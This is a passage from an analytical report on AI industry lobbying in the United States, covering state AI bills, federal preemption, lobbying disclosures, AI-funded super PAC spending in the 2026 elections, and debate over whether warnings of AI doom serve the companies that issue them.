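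OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should be federal. Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, while Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it. Anthropic at first offered support only if Wiener amended the bill, because it wanted the state to punish companies for actual harm rather than for insufficient precautions. Wiener accepted many of its changes, and Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, so it would not cover smaller models used in dangerous settings.

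Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who reveal dangers. It doesn't require audits or a way to shut models down. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before the signing and said it formalised what leading companies already did. OpenAI asked Newsom to count a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, but the law has no general exemption of that kind.

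Anthropic's remark helps to explain both why SB 53 passed and the law's main weakness. A company must publish a safety plan and can be fined for breaking it, but it largely decides how demanding the plan is.

### The drive to override the states

Wiener's bills made it seem that binding rules would come from state legislatures. According to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026), OpenAI proposed to the American government in March 2025 that companies get regulatory relief in return for cooperating with it. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei, writing in the New York Times, called the ten-year bar too blunt an instrument. Forty state attorneys general and many Republican governors also opposed it, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted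 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

The White House then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. A president cannot cancel a state law by decree, so Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, pressures the states indirectly. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

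No court had settled the question by late November, but some states had already changed course. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court ruled, the state replaced it with one based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia wrote a bill much like SB 53. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". A House committee had approved it without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Republican primary voters don't seem to have minded Fiefia's part in the bill, since he beat a sitting state senator in June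 by 69.5 percent to 30.5.

In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, opposed a broad AI bill and asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it.

CCIA's main argument is that a company operating in fifty states may have to satisfy fifty sets of rules. Its president, Matt Schruers, gives the example of laws that require services to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they may keep to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He thinks such conflicts hurt small businesses most. The number of state laws is growing. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

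CCIA also claims that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). So 94 percent of the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity, and citing it weakens the group's complaint about conflicting rules.

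### Trading audits for preemption

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that offered each wing of the lobby something it wanted. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required the leading developers to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

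Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected to the offer within hours. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a letter that technology companies would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later said in a panel debate in Washington that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reported.

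Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it would stop states from imposing new requirements on them for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. But the three restricted areas are the ones a state would most need to regulate to guard against a catastrophe, and they include the main parts of Utah's bill.

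On 19 November Trahan proposed changing this part of the bill from a ceiling to a floor, so that it would override only state rules that protect people less than the federal law does. If the federal law required an audit every two years and a state required one every year, the July text would override the state's rule, while Trahan's version would leave it in place. Her change would remove most of what the industry wants from preemption, since companies would still face different rules in different states. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

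### The White House accord

While Congress argued over binding rules, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord with Trump on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls, supervision by their boards, and outside audits, according to Infobae. The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding".

In the accord, both wings agreed to audits, which Altman had requested in 2023 and accelerationists had resisted in SB 1047. But audits matter most when a company dislikes the findings, and because the accord is voluntary, the company can ignore them without breaking any law. The accord also didn't protect its signers from existing law, and the FTC has sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and privacy.

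In a related request that is still open, OpenAI lobbied during the summer for protection from antitrust law when rival companies share information. Competitors that agree to limit what they produce may be running an illegal cartel, so a joint decision to slow down for safety could be risky even if every company wanted it. An exemption would remove that obstacle, but a loosely written one could also let a few large companies coordinate against everyone else.

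The lobby in Morozov's broad sense has had more success persuading officials that AGI is coming. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) complained that governments were accepting this claim from companies whose investors depend on it. He cited a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. He wants officials to be doubly suspicious when a company uses AGI to justify a policy. The survey asked about only one route to AGI and predates the 2026 models, so it is weak evidence about timing now. But his advice doesn't depend on the survey, because officials can prepare for AGI without letting its developers define the term or set the policy.

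### Chips, and Congress since the elections

Nvidia got the most valuable concession, a loosening of US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments.

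That success now looks fragile. Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and Nvidia's board took him back 11 days later under pressure from Trump. Lau and colleagues report that his return strengthened a bipartisan effort to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both support adding some restrictions. The Commerce Department has also issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries.

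Congress has otherwise done little since the elections on 3 November, which gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. In September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permits and require protections for people whose electricity bills rise because of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill still needs a final vote. More than two dozen House members have also formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Any bill the new Congress passes will need Trump's signature or enough votes to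 override his veto.

### What the lobbying disclosures show

The figures are companies' reported quarterly spending on federal lobbying in 2026, in millions of dollars. First-quarter figures come from Tech Oversight, a group critical of the industry, and second-quarter figures from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). The third-quarter figures for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI come from Infobae, and Meta's comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

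| Company | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a record amount on lobbying in the third quarter, but their combined $5.79 million was slightly less than Meta spent alone. Meta also lobbies on many subjects besides AI. Anthropic's spending has grown quickly for a company of its age. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

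#### Why the totals differ

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, gives a higher total, about $7.5 million, for the same three companies and quarter in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Infobae attributes the difference to accounting. Nvidia reports under the tax code's definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law. The tax-code method also counts lobbying of local legislatures, according to the law firm Nossaman's *Do You Need to Include Local Lobbying* (2018). This makes Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the other two, but it can't explain why adding up the same three filings gives two different totals.

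More likely, POGO also counted what outside lobbying firms reported earning from these companies. Under U.S. House of Representatives guidance, a company should include its payments to such firms in its own total, so adding the firms' reports would count that money twice. POGO says spending rose by 22 percent from the second quarter, which implies an earlier total of about $6.1 million, while the companies' own filings for that quarter add up to $4.42 million. The gap is about $1.7 million in both quarters, which fits this explanation because outside lobbyists often charge a fixed monthly fee. This is an inference, and until someone confirms it, $5.79 million is the safer figure.

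Broader counts give far larger sums. Lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google led that spending, so the total is a much better measure of AI politics in general than of a campaign for AGI.

#### Why spending doesn't prove influence

As Exame points out, a company's lobbying report doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed each part of a bill, or whether any official changed a decision. Anthropic's latest report mentions the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data centre developers pay for the electricity costs they cause, but the entry doesn't show which side Anthropic took.

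Companies also spend more on lobbying when they are in trouble. Anthropic spent more than four times as much in the first quarter of 2026 as it had a year earlier, and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) links the increase to the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. A rise in spending can therefore be a sign that a company is losing. Large technology companies had spent heavily for years before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the bar on state laws.

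The reports can also miss much of a company's influence. Under the House guidance, an employee counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20 percent of his working time for the client on lobbying, so a chief executive can talk to the president several times a year without registering. Huang's personal access to Trump probably did more for Nvidia's chip sales than its registered lobbyists. Federal reports also omit most corporate lobbying in state capitals and Brussels.

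Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that lobbying has to be considered together with the far larger sums that people and companies in the industry have spent on elections through super PACs. It says that candidates who owe their seats to this money are more likely to side with the donors. That is plausible, but lobbying reports alone could neither confirm nor refute it.

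Anthropic backed SB 53 and lobbies for safety standards. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO itself notes that some companies want more oversight. Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia have not asked for the rules Anthropic prefers, though someone could still think those rules are too weak.

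### Where the two wings agree and differ

Both wings want the federal government to set the main rules, although they disagree about how strict these should be. Both also want more electricity and data centres. Anthropic said in 2025 that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of power by 2028, roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors, and asked for faster permits. Older technology companies want similar things. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that Amazon's lobbyists have worked on "grid modernization" and "energy production", and Oracle's on power for AI data centres. OpenAI is hard to place in either wing, because it shares Anthropic's fears about superintelligence but has been closer to the accelerationists on state laws.

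| Issue | Safety-minded builders | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|
| One national rule | Yes, with real safety duties | Yes, with as few duties as possible |
| Computing power and energy | More data centres and faster permits | The same |
| Audits | Altman asked for independent audits in 2023 | Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, which required them; Nvidia accepted voluntary ones |
| State laws | Anthropic backed SB 53; OpenAI opposed SB 1047 | Congress should override them |
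| Chip exports to China | Anthropic wants tighter limits | Nvidia wants to sell more |

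## What did AI money do in the elections of 2026?

Both wings of the AGI lobby spent heavily on the elections of November 2026, through rival networks of super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates, so it mostly buys its own advertisements for or against them. The accelerationists' network was Leading the Future, and the safety-minded builders' was Public First. Together they spent at least $117 million, according to Bloomberg figures republished by NDTV Profit. That is a lot for a single issue, but about a hundredth of the $11.6 billion in political advertising that AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* projects for the whole cycle.

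### The two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Its largest donors are Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, their firm, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway also gave money. The network has one arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

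Republican consultant Zac Moffatt and Democratic consultant Josh Vlasto run it. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reported that Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake raised a huge fund, attacked candidates who wanted stricter rules and helped friendly ones in both parties. It spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, and a major cryptocurrency bill later became law, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

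Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Public First also has an arm for each party, and a non-profit, Public First Action, that doesn't disclose its donors. Anthropic announced its first gift, of $20 million, in February 2026. By September the non-profit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

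*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave money to Public First on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. This restriction probably matters less than it seems to, because Public First can use Anthropic's money to educate the public and save other donors' money for candidates. Amodei separately gave the group $1 million of his own.

The networks disagree chiefly about whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. Leading the Future wants one national framework, and its non-profit, Build American AI, has urged Congress to override state laws. Public First opposes preemption without adequate federal safeguards. Both sides leave room for compromise. Vlasto, of Leading the Future, told CNBC that his group isn't against state laws as such, and Carson, of Public First, said preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress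 passed a comprehensive law. Both networks promote AI, and neither campaigns for the halt that stop advocates want.

### The contest over Alex Bores

The networks mostly avoided each other's races, but both spent heavily on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. They were fighting over one candidate, Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had worked as a data scientist at Palantir.

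Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill covering AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue. The version the legislature passed required them to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state's attorney general. They also had to ensure their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in economic losses, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Governor Kathy Hochul got lawmakers to weaken the reporting duties and penalties, bringing the law closer to California's, and signed it in December 2025. Leading the Future supported the final law but still fought Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stricter version.

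Think Big released its first television advertisement against Bores that month. It claimed that his "dysfunctional bureaucrats" would cost New York jobs, and that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried backed him. Popular Information called the Bankman-Fried claim inaccurate and traced Bores's support to individual effective altruists. But Wieder's *'I got crushed'* reports that Bankman-Fried's super PAC spent $100,000 supporting Bores when he first ran for the assembly in 2022.

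Think Big also attacked Bores over Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations. Bores says he left the company over that work, and Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was helping to pay for the attacks. Public First's Democratic arm replied that right-wing billionaires were trying to buy the seat, according to NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*. Another of its advertisements did discuss AI, praising Bores as a computer engineer who saw "how dangerous unregulated AI could be". A smaller group, Dream NYC, spent more than $1.7 million to support him. Its two largest donors worked on AI safety, one at Anthropic and the other at OpenAI.

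By Bloomberg's count, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores and Public First spent $15 million for him. Sledge used federal records and found a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks. On 23 June Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another member of the assembly.

Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but its money may not have been the reason. Bores's side spent almost twice as much and still lost, and one crowded primary can't show what would have happened without either network. The district didn't reject regulation either, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

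The network may have cared more about influencing other politicians than about this seat. Molly White, a technology writer who tracks the industry's election spending, thinks one junior member of Congress would have had little effect on AI law. She told NPR that a major aim was to send a message to candidates who might support stricter rules (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). The effect of such a message is hard to measure, because a legislator who decides not to sponsor a bill leaves no record of that decision.

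Leading the Future also lost some support because of its attack on Bores. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

### The results in November

By Bloomberg's count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two races still undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. They included the architects of two broad state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado.

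Leading the Future placed its largest bet of the general election on Darline Graham, a Republican who had taken over the South Carolina Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. In an August debate she said, "We need to build data centers." Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

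Reports agree fairly well on how much was spent backing Graham, but less well on which committee paid. Bloomberg reports that Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million, while Stan reports $4.8 million from two linked super PACs. One of these was Building the Future, a new committee. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, attributes the whole $4.8 million to it. *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, UA.News' summary of TechCrunch's reporting, divides the sum between Building the Future and American Mission.

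Figures for the networks' total spending vary much more, mainly because they cover different things. The lowest comes from a Newsweek analysis that appears in Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms*.

| Source | What the figure covers | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit, from Bloomberg | Public First's midterm spending, by its own numbers | over 63 |
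| NDTV Profit, from Bloomberg | Leading the Future's midterm spending | at least 54 |
| Stan, from White's tracker | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | 79 |
| Sledge | Both networks' spending on congressional primaries | 50.7 |
| UA.News, from TechCrunch | Leading the Future's spending on primaries | 27.38 |
| Stan, from WIRED | Leading the Future's spending on the general election | about 10 |
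| Financial Express, from Newsweek | Pro-AI groups' spending on candidates, without non-profits | over 29 |

Leading the Future spent about $37 million on primaries and the general election, some $17 million less than Bloomberg's figure. More than $2 million of the difference went on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, whose race wasn't a congressional one. Bloomberg doesn't break down the rest, which may include staff, consultants and advertising that names no candidate. Newsweek's figure seems to cover only money spent in support of candidates. Subtracting the $8 million spent against Bores from the $37 million leaves $29 million, close to Newsweek's total, although the two counts may not include exactly the same committees.

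Public First's $63 million is harder to check. If Leading the Future spent $27.4 million of the two networks' total for primaries, Public First spent about $23 million on them. Some of the remaining $40 million went to the general election, and much of it was probably the non-profit's spending on public education, which need not appear in election filings as support for a candidate. All these figures predate the committees' post-election reports to the Federal Election Commission, so they may still change.

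### What the win rates show

Leading the Future's win rate of 85 percent is weak evidence that its money worked, because it backed many candidates who were likely to win anyway. Sledge found in late October that 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. As a hypothetical example, suppose a network supports 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 97 percent chance of winning, and eight in close races, each with a 40 percent chance. It can expect 42 of the 48 to win even if its money doesn't change any votes.

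Money can matter more in a primary, where voters often know little about the candidates, and in a safe district the primary largely decides who goes to Congress. By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and one had lost, while Public First's only loss was Bores. But in primaries too, both networks could choose candidates who were already likely to win. When Leading the Future announced $1.5 million for three Republicans in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, Trump had already endorsed two of them, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

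Counting seats also leaves out how much was spent on each one. White's *Election results* covers primaries for 88 seats in which cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had spent money. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of their money was spent on the winning side.

The national swing to the Democrats makes the November results even harder to interpret. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and most of the Republicans that either AI network backed in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Graham might have lost without Leading the Future's help, and Rutinel might have won without Public First's. Other political spending failed too. Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where they lost nearly every statewide race. A better test would compare similar candidates in similar districts,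 some with AI money and some without, but even that would be weak because the two networks backed only 65 congressional candidates between them, and few were in close races.

Winning candidates also don't always do what their backers want. Donalds supported state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. That helps a group that wants to block a bill, since 41 senators can be enough to stop it. But the national law Leading the Future wants would normally need 60 votes too.

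### How much of the advertising was about catastrophe?

When Leading the Future launched, the Washington Post reported that it aimed "to quash a philosophical debate" about the risk of AI overpowering humanity, as quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*. Little of that debate appeared in either network's advertising, most of which didn't mention AI, according to Wieder. In Utah, Public First's Republican arm quoted Trump's praise of Representative Celeste Maloy. In Oregon, an advertisement praised the Democrat Val Hoyle for standing up to drug companies. In Texas, American Mission promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior", and its closest reference to AI was to technology investment to "defeat China", as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

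Carson told NBC News that AI "isn't the first thing on every voter's mind", and that people worry about the cost of living and corruption. Groups with other causes, such as Israel and cryptocurrency, also campaign on whatever is most likely to win the seat. Advertisements about other issues can help elect a candidate, but they don't give the candidate a mandate on AI.

Build American AI may have used the fear of catastrophe in a different way. In June the Midas Project, a watchdog group, linked it to JonathanDoomer, a social media account that posed as a critic of AI and posted memes promoting violence to stop AI. Build American AI said such accounts were not a core part of its strategy.

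Candidates, parties and other outside groups talked about the industry much more openly, but mostly about data centres. Otterbein and Thompson (2026) report in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* that almost all of the $173 million spent on data-centre advertisements in the general election went to negative ones. AdImpact found no commercial that openly made the case for data centres. Democrats spent $140 million of the total, more than the two AI networks together spent on the whole election.

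Political advertisements on Facebook and Instagram turned against data centres between January and October, according to Pew Research Center's *On Facebook and Instagram, Political Ads Are Increasingly Critical of Data Centers* (2026). In January, 42 percent of those that mentioned data centres supported them and 31 percent opposed them. By October, only 3 percent supported them and 57 percent opposed them. Pew checked whether each advertisement mentioned large corporations, energy, water, the environment, jobs or taxes, but had no category for losing control of AI.

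The best evidence on other themes comes from Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for the industry. Its study *The AI Election* (2026) found advertising about technology companies in 136 races for Congress or governor. The most common messages linked the companies and their data centres to the cost of living or to corruption, while warnings about AI's dangers were one of several less common themes. The search terms the group lists include "data center", "big tech" and "online safety" but not "extinction" or "superintelligence", so it may have missed some warnings. Neither study gives a figure for advertisements about catastrophe, but the share was probably very small.

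Some of the anger at data centres may still come from a wider fear of AI. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* links it to worries about jobs and the loss of human agency, as well as to electricity bills. Voting against a data centre that would house superintelligence is one way for voters to act on their fear of it, since they can't vote against the technology directly.

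At least one prominent politician did mention extinction. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator who won re-election in Georgia, used the AI industry's own warning to criticize it. He said that "tech titans build bunkers" while they warn that the AI they are creating could cause human extinction.

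## Do warnings of doom serve the companies that issue them?

Ossoff used the AI industry's warning against it, but many critics think the warning helps the industry. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Vice President JD Vance asked why the largest AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, according to The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, an article hostile to the safety movement. Critics on the left had been asking much the same question since 2023. Their answers usually combine four claims, any of which could be true without the others.

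| Claim | What should follow if it is true |
|---|---|
| Danger advertises the product | Companies that warn attract more money than similar companies that don't |
| Talk of extinction distracts from present harms | Companies welcome rules about distant catastrophes and resist rules about what they sell now |
| Fear justifies rules that shut out rivals | The rules these companies support cost small firms more than large ones |
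| Warnings make AGI seem inevitable | Governments prepare for AGI and stop asking whether anyone should build it |

### Danger as advertising

The argument that warnings of doom work as advertising is that a machine clever enough to kill everyone must also be clever enough to do office work such as accounting. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) also explains how a product that nobody can define attracts capital. Ordinary hype ends in disappointment when a product comes late or works badly. People know what insulin is supposed to do, for example, so they can tell when a new kind has failed. But AGI has no agreed definition, use, date or business model, so each investor can imagine whatever market seems most attractive, and no single failure shows that the promise was false. Belsunces Gonçalves calls this "deep hype".

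In this account, threats of extinction and promises of abundance both make the technology seem immensely powerful, but the threats also let its makers present themselves as humanity's guardians. Belsunces Gonçalves gives the example of Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers a system of identity and finance for a world full of AI. Altman can therefore profit both from the technology he warns about and from protection against it.

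The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made a similar argument in 2025. It claims that warnings of extinction produce a "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to discourage interest in something increases that interest. It says the warnings draw attention to AI systems, encourage people to use them and strengthen the companies.

There is little evidence that warnings of doom attract investors. Belsunces Gonçalves points to OpenAI's funding round of April 2025, which raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. That shows investors wanted a share of OpenAI, but not that its warnings attracted them. Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI dates from January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT and before either of that year's open letters. A better example is Safe Superintelligence, which AI Now also mentions. Investors valued it at $30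 billion in March 2025, although it had nothing to sell. But they may have invested because of Sutskever's record as a scientist rather than his fears about AI.

Some of the most successful companies in AI also avoid such warnings. According to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026), Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft are trying to spread a more positive message because the public is turning against the technology. They presumably wouldn't do this if fear were good for sales. A proper test would compare the change in a company's value just after a warning with the change at similar companies. Neither Belsunces Gonçalves nor AI Now attempts this test, which is difficult because a private company usually gets a new valuation only when it raises money.

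In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger and safety advocate Zvi Mowshowitz gives another reason to doubt that the warnings are marketing. He says that AI companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction, mostly through social pressure but sometimes by withholding permission, and that some people have to resign to speak. Companies that used fear as marketing would encourage such talk. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories publicly endorsed slowing frontier AI development. A company might also want its chief executive to give a careful warning without wanting its engineers to improvise their own.

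### Attention and present harms

James O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema magazine in December 2025, makes the fullest case that the warnings distract from present harms. O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, describes Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices set their routes and monitor their breaks. He also describes people, mostly in poorer countries, who look at images of abuse all day so that AI systems can learn to filter them. He calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power" and thinks it turns political questions about such work into abstract puzzles about controlling a future machine.

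O'Sullivan draws his evidence from what governments have done. President Biden's 2023 executive order mentioned civil rights and labour, but placed its strongest requirements on developers of very large models. Britain set up a taskforce concerned mainly with extreme risks. O'Sullivan also objects to the EU AI Act's provisions on systemic risks, though he concedes that the Act tries to regulate present harms too.

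*AGI Hype*, an essay on a forum for people interested in AI safety, explains why a company might want this. It considers whether governments write rules for AGI or for ordinary AI, and whether AGI ever arrives:

- If governments write rules for AGI and it never arrives, companies can sell ordinary AI with few restrictions.
- If governments write rules for ordinary AI and AGI never arrives, companies have less power and freedom.
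- If AGI does arrive, nobody can say how either kind of rule would affect the companies.

A company that cares only about profit should therefore want governments to concentrate on AGI. According to the essay, however, this only describes an incentive, and nobody can prove what executives intend.

OpenAI's conduct in the spring of 2023 fits this reasoning well. Altman proposed an international inspectorate for superintelligence in the same week that he complained about the EU's draft rules for systems like ChatGPT. But OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, a California bill mainly about preventing catastrophes, which it should have welcomed if it simply preferred that kind of rule. Both cases fit a narrower claim, that OpenAI supported strict rules while they were proposals about future machines and was much less keen once a legislature was about to pass some.

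It's harder to show that the warnings made governments neglect anything, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested only individual readers. Colorado's legislators still had present harms in mind when they passed their broad AI law a year after the two open letters. Lawsuits damaged that law more than any lack of attention did.

O'Sullivan's examples also lack a comparison. Governments placed heavy duties on the largest models, but the examples can't show that the same officials would have placed those duties on warehouse software if there had been no talk of extinction.

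### Rules that shut out rivals

The claim about rivals is the most popular of the four, and people on both the left and the right make it. Regulatory capture could certainly happen in the AI industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), drawing on work by Thomas Metcalf, gives three reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise ask for advice, and much of it comes from companies with a stake in the answer.

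The Dossier applies this argument to Amodei's call for a slower pace. It says that he wants an AI "cartel", and that smaller competitors would face "impossibly high compliance costs" that kept them from catching up with the companies already ahead.

But the rules these companies have supported mostly exempt small firms. OpenAI's 2023 proposal left models below a high capability threshold free of licences and audits. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its main duties on the largest developers. Neither puts much burden on a start-up that builds an app on somebody else's model.

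The burden would fall more heavily on a challenger that had just crossed the threshold. A hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 5 percent for one with $100 million. Still, $5 million is a small sum for any company that spends hundreds of millions on training a model.

Two other proposals fit the claim better. Under the licensing system that Altman recommended in 2023, an agency could have refused a rival permission to build its model. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip exports to China, which would directly hurt its Chinese competitors. The security argument for those limits is serious, but they would benefit Anthropic even if the argument were wrong.

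Whether a slowdown protects the leading companies depends on how governments design it. If every company has to stop at the same level of capability, the followers can catch up, but if every company has to advance more slowly from where it is now, the leaders stay ahead. Small firms therefore have good reason to ask which kind of slowdown Amodei means.

Not all opponents of regulation accept that AI companies want rules in order to keep out rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, yet says that in recent decades technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. It predicts that many other groups whose incomes AI threatens, including universities, lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, would put pressure on a regulator.

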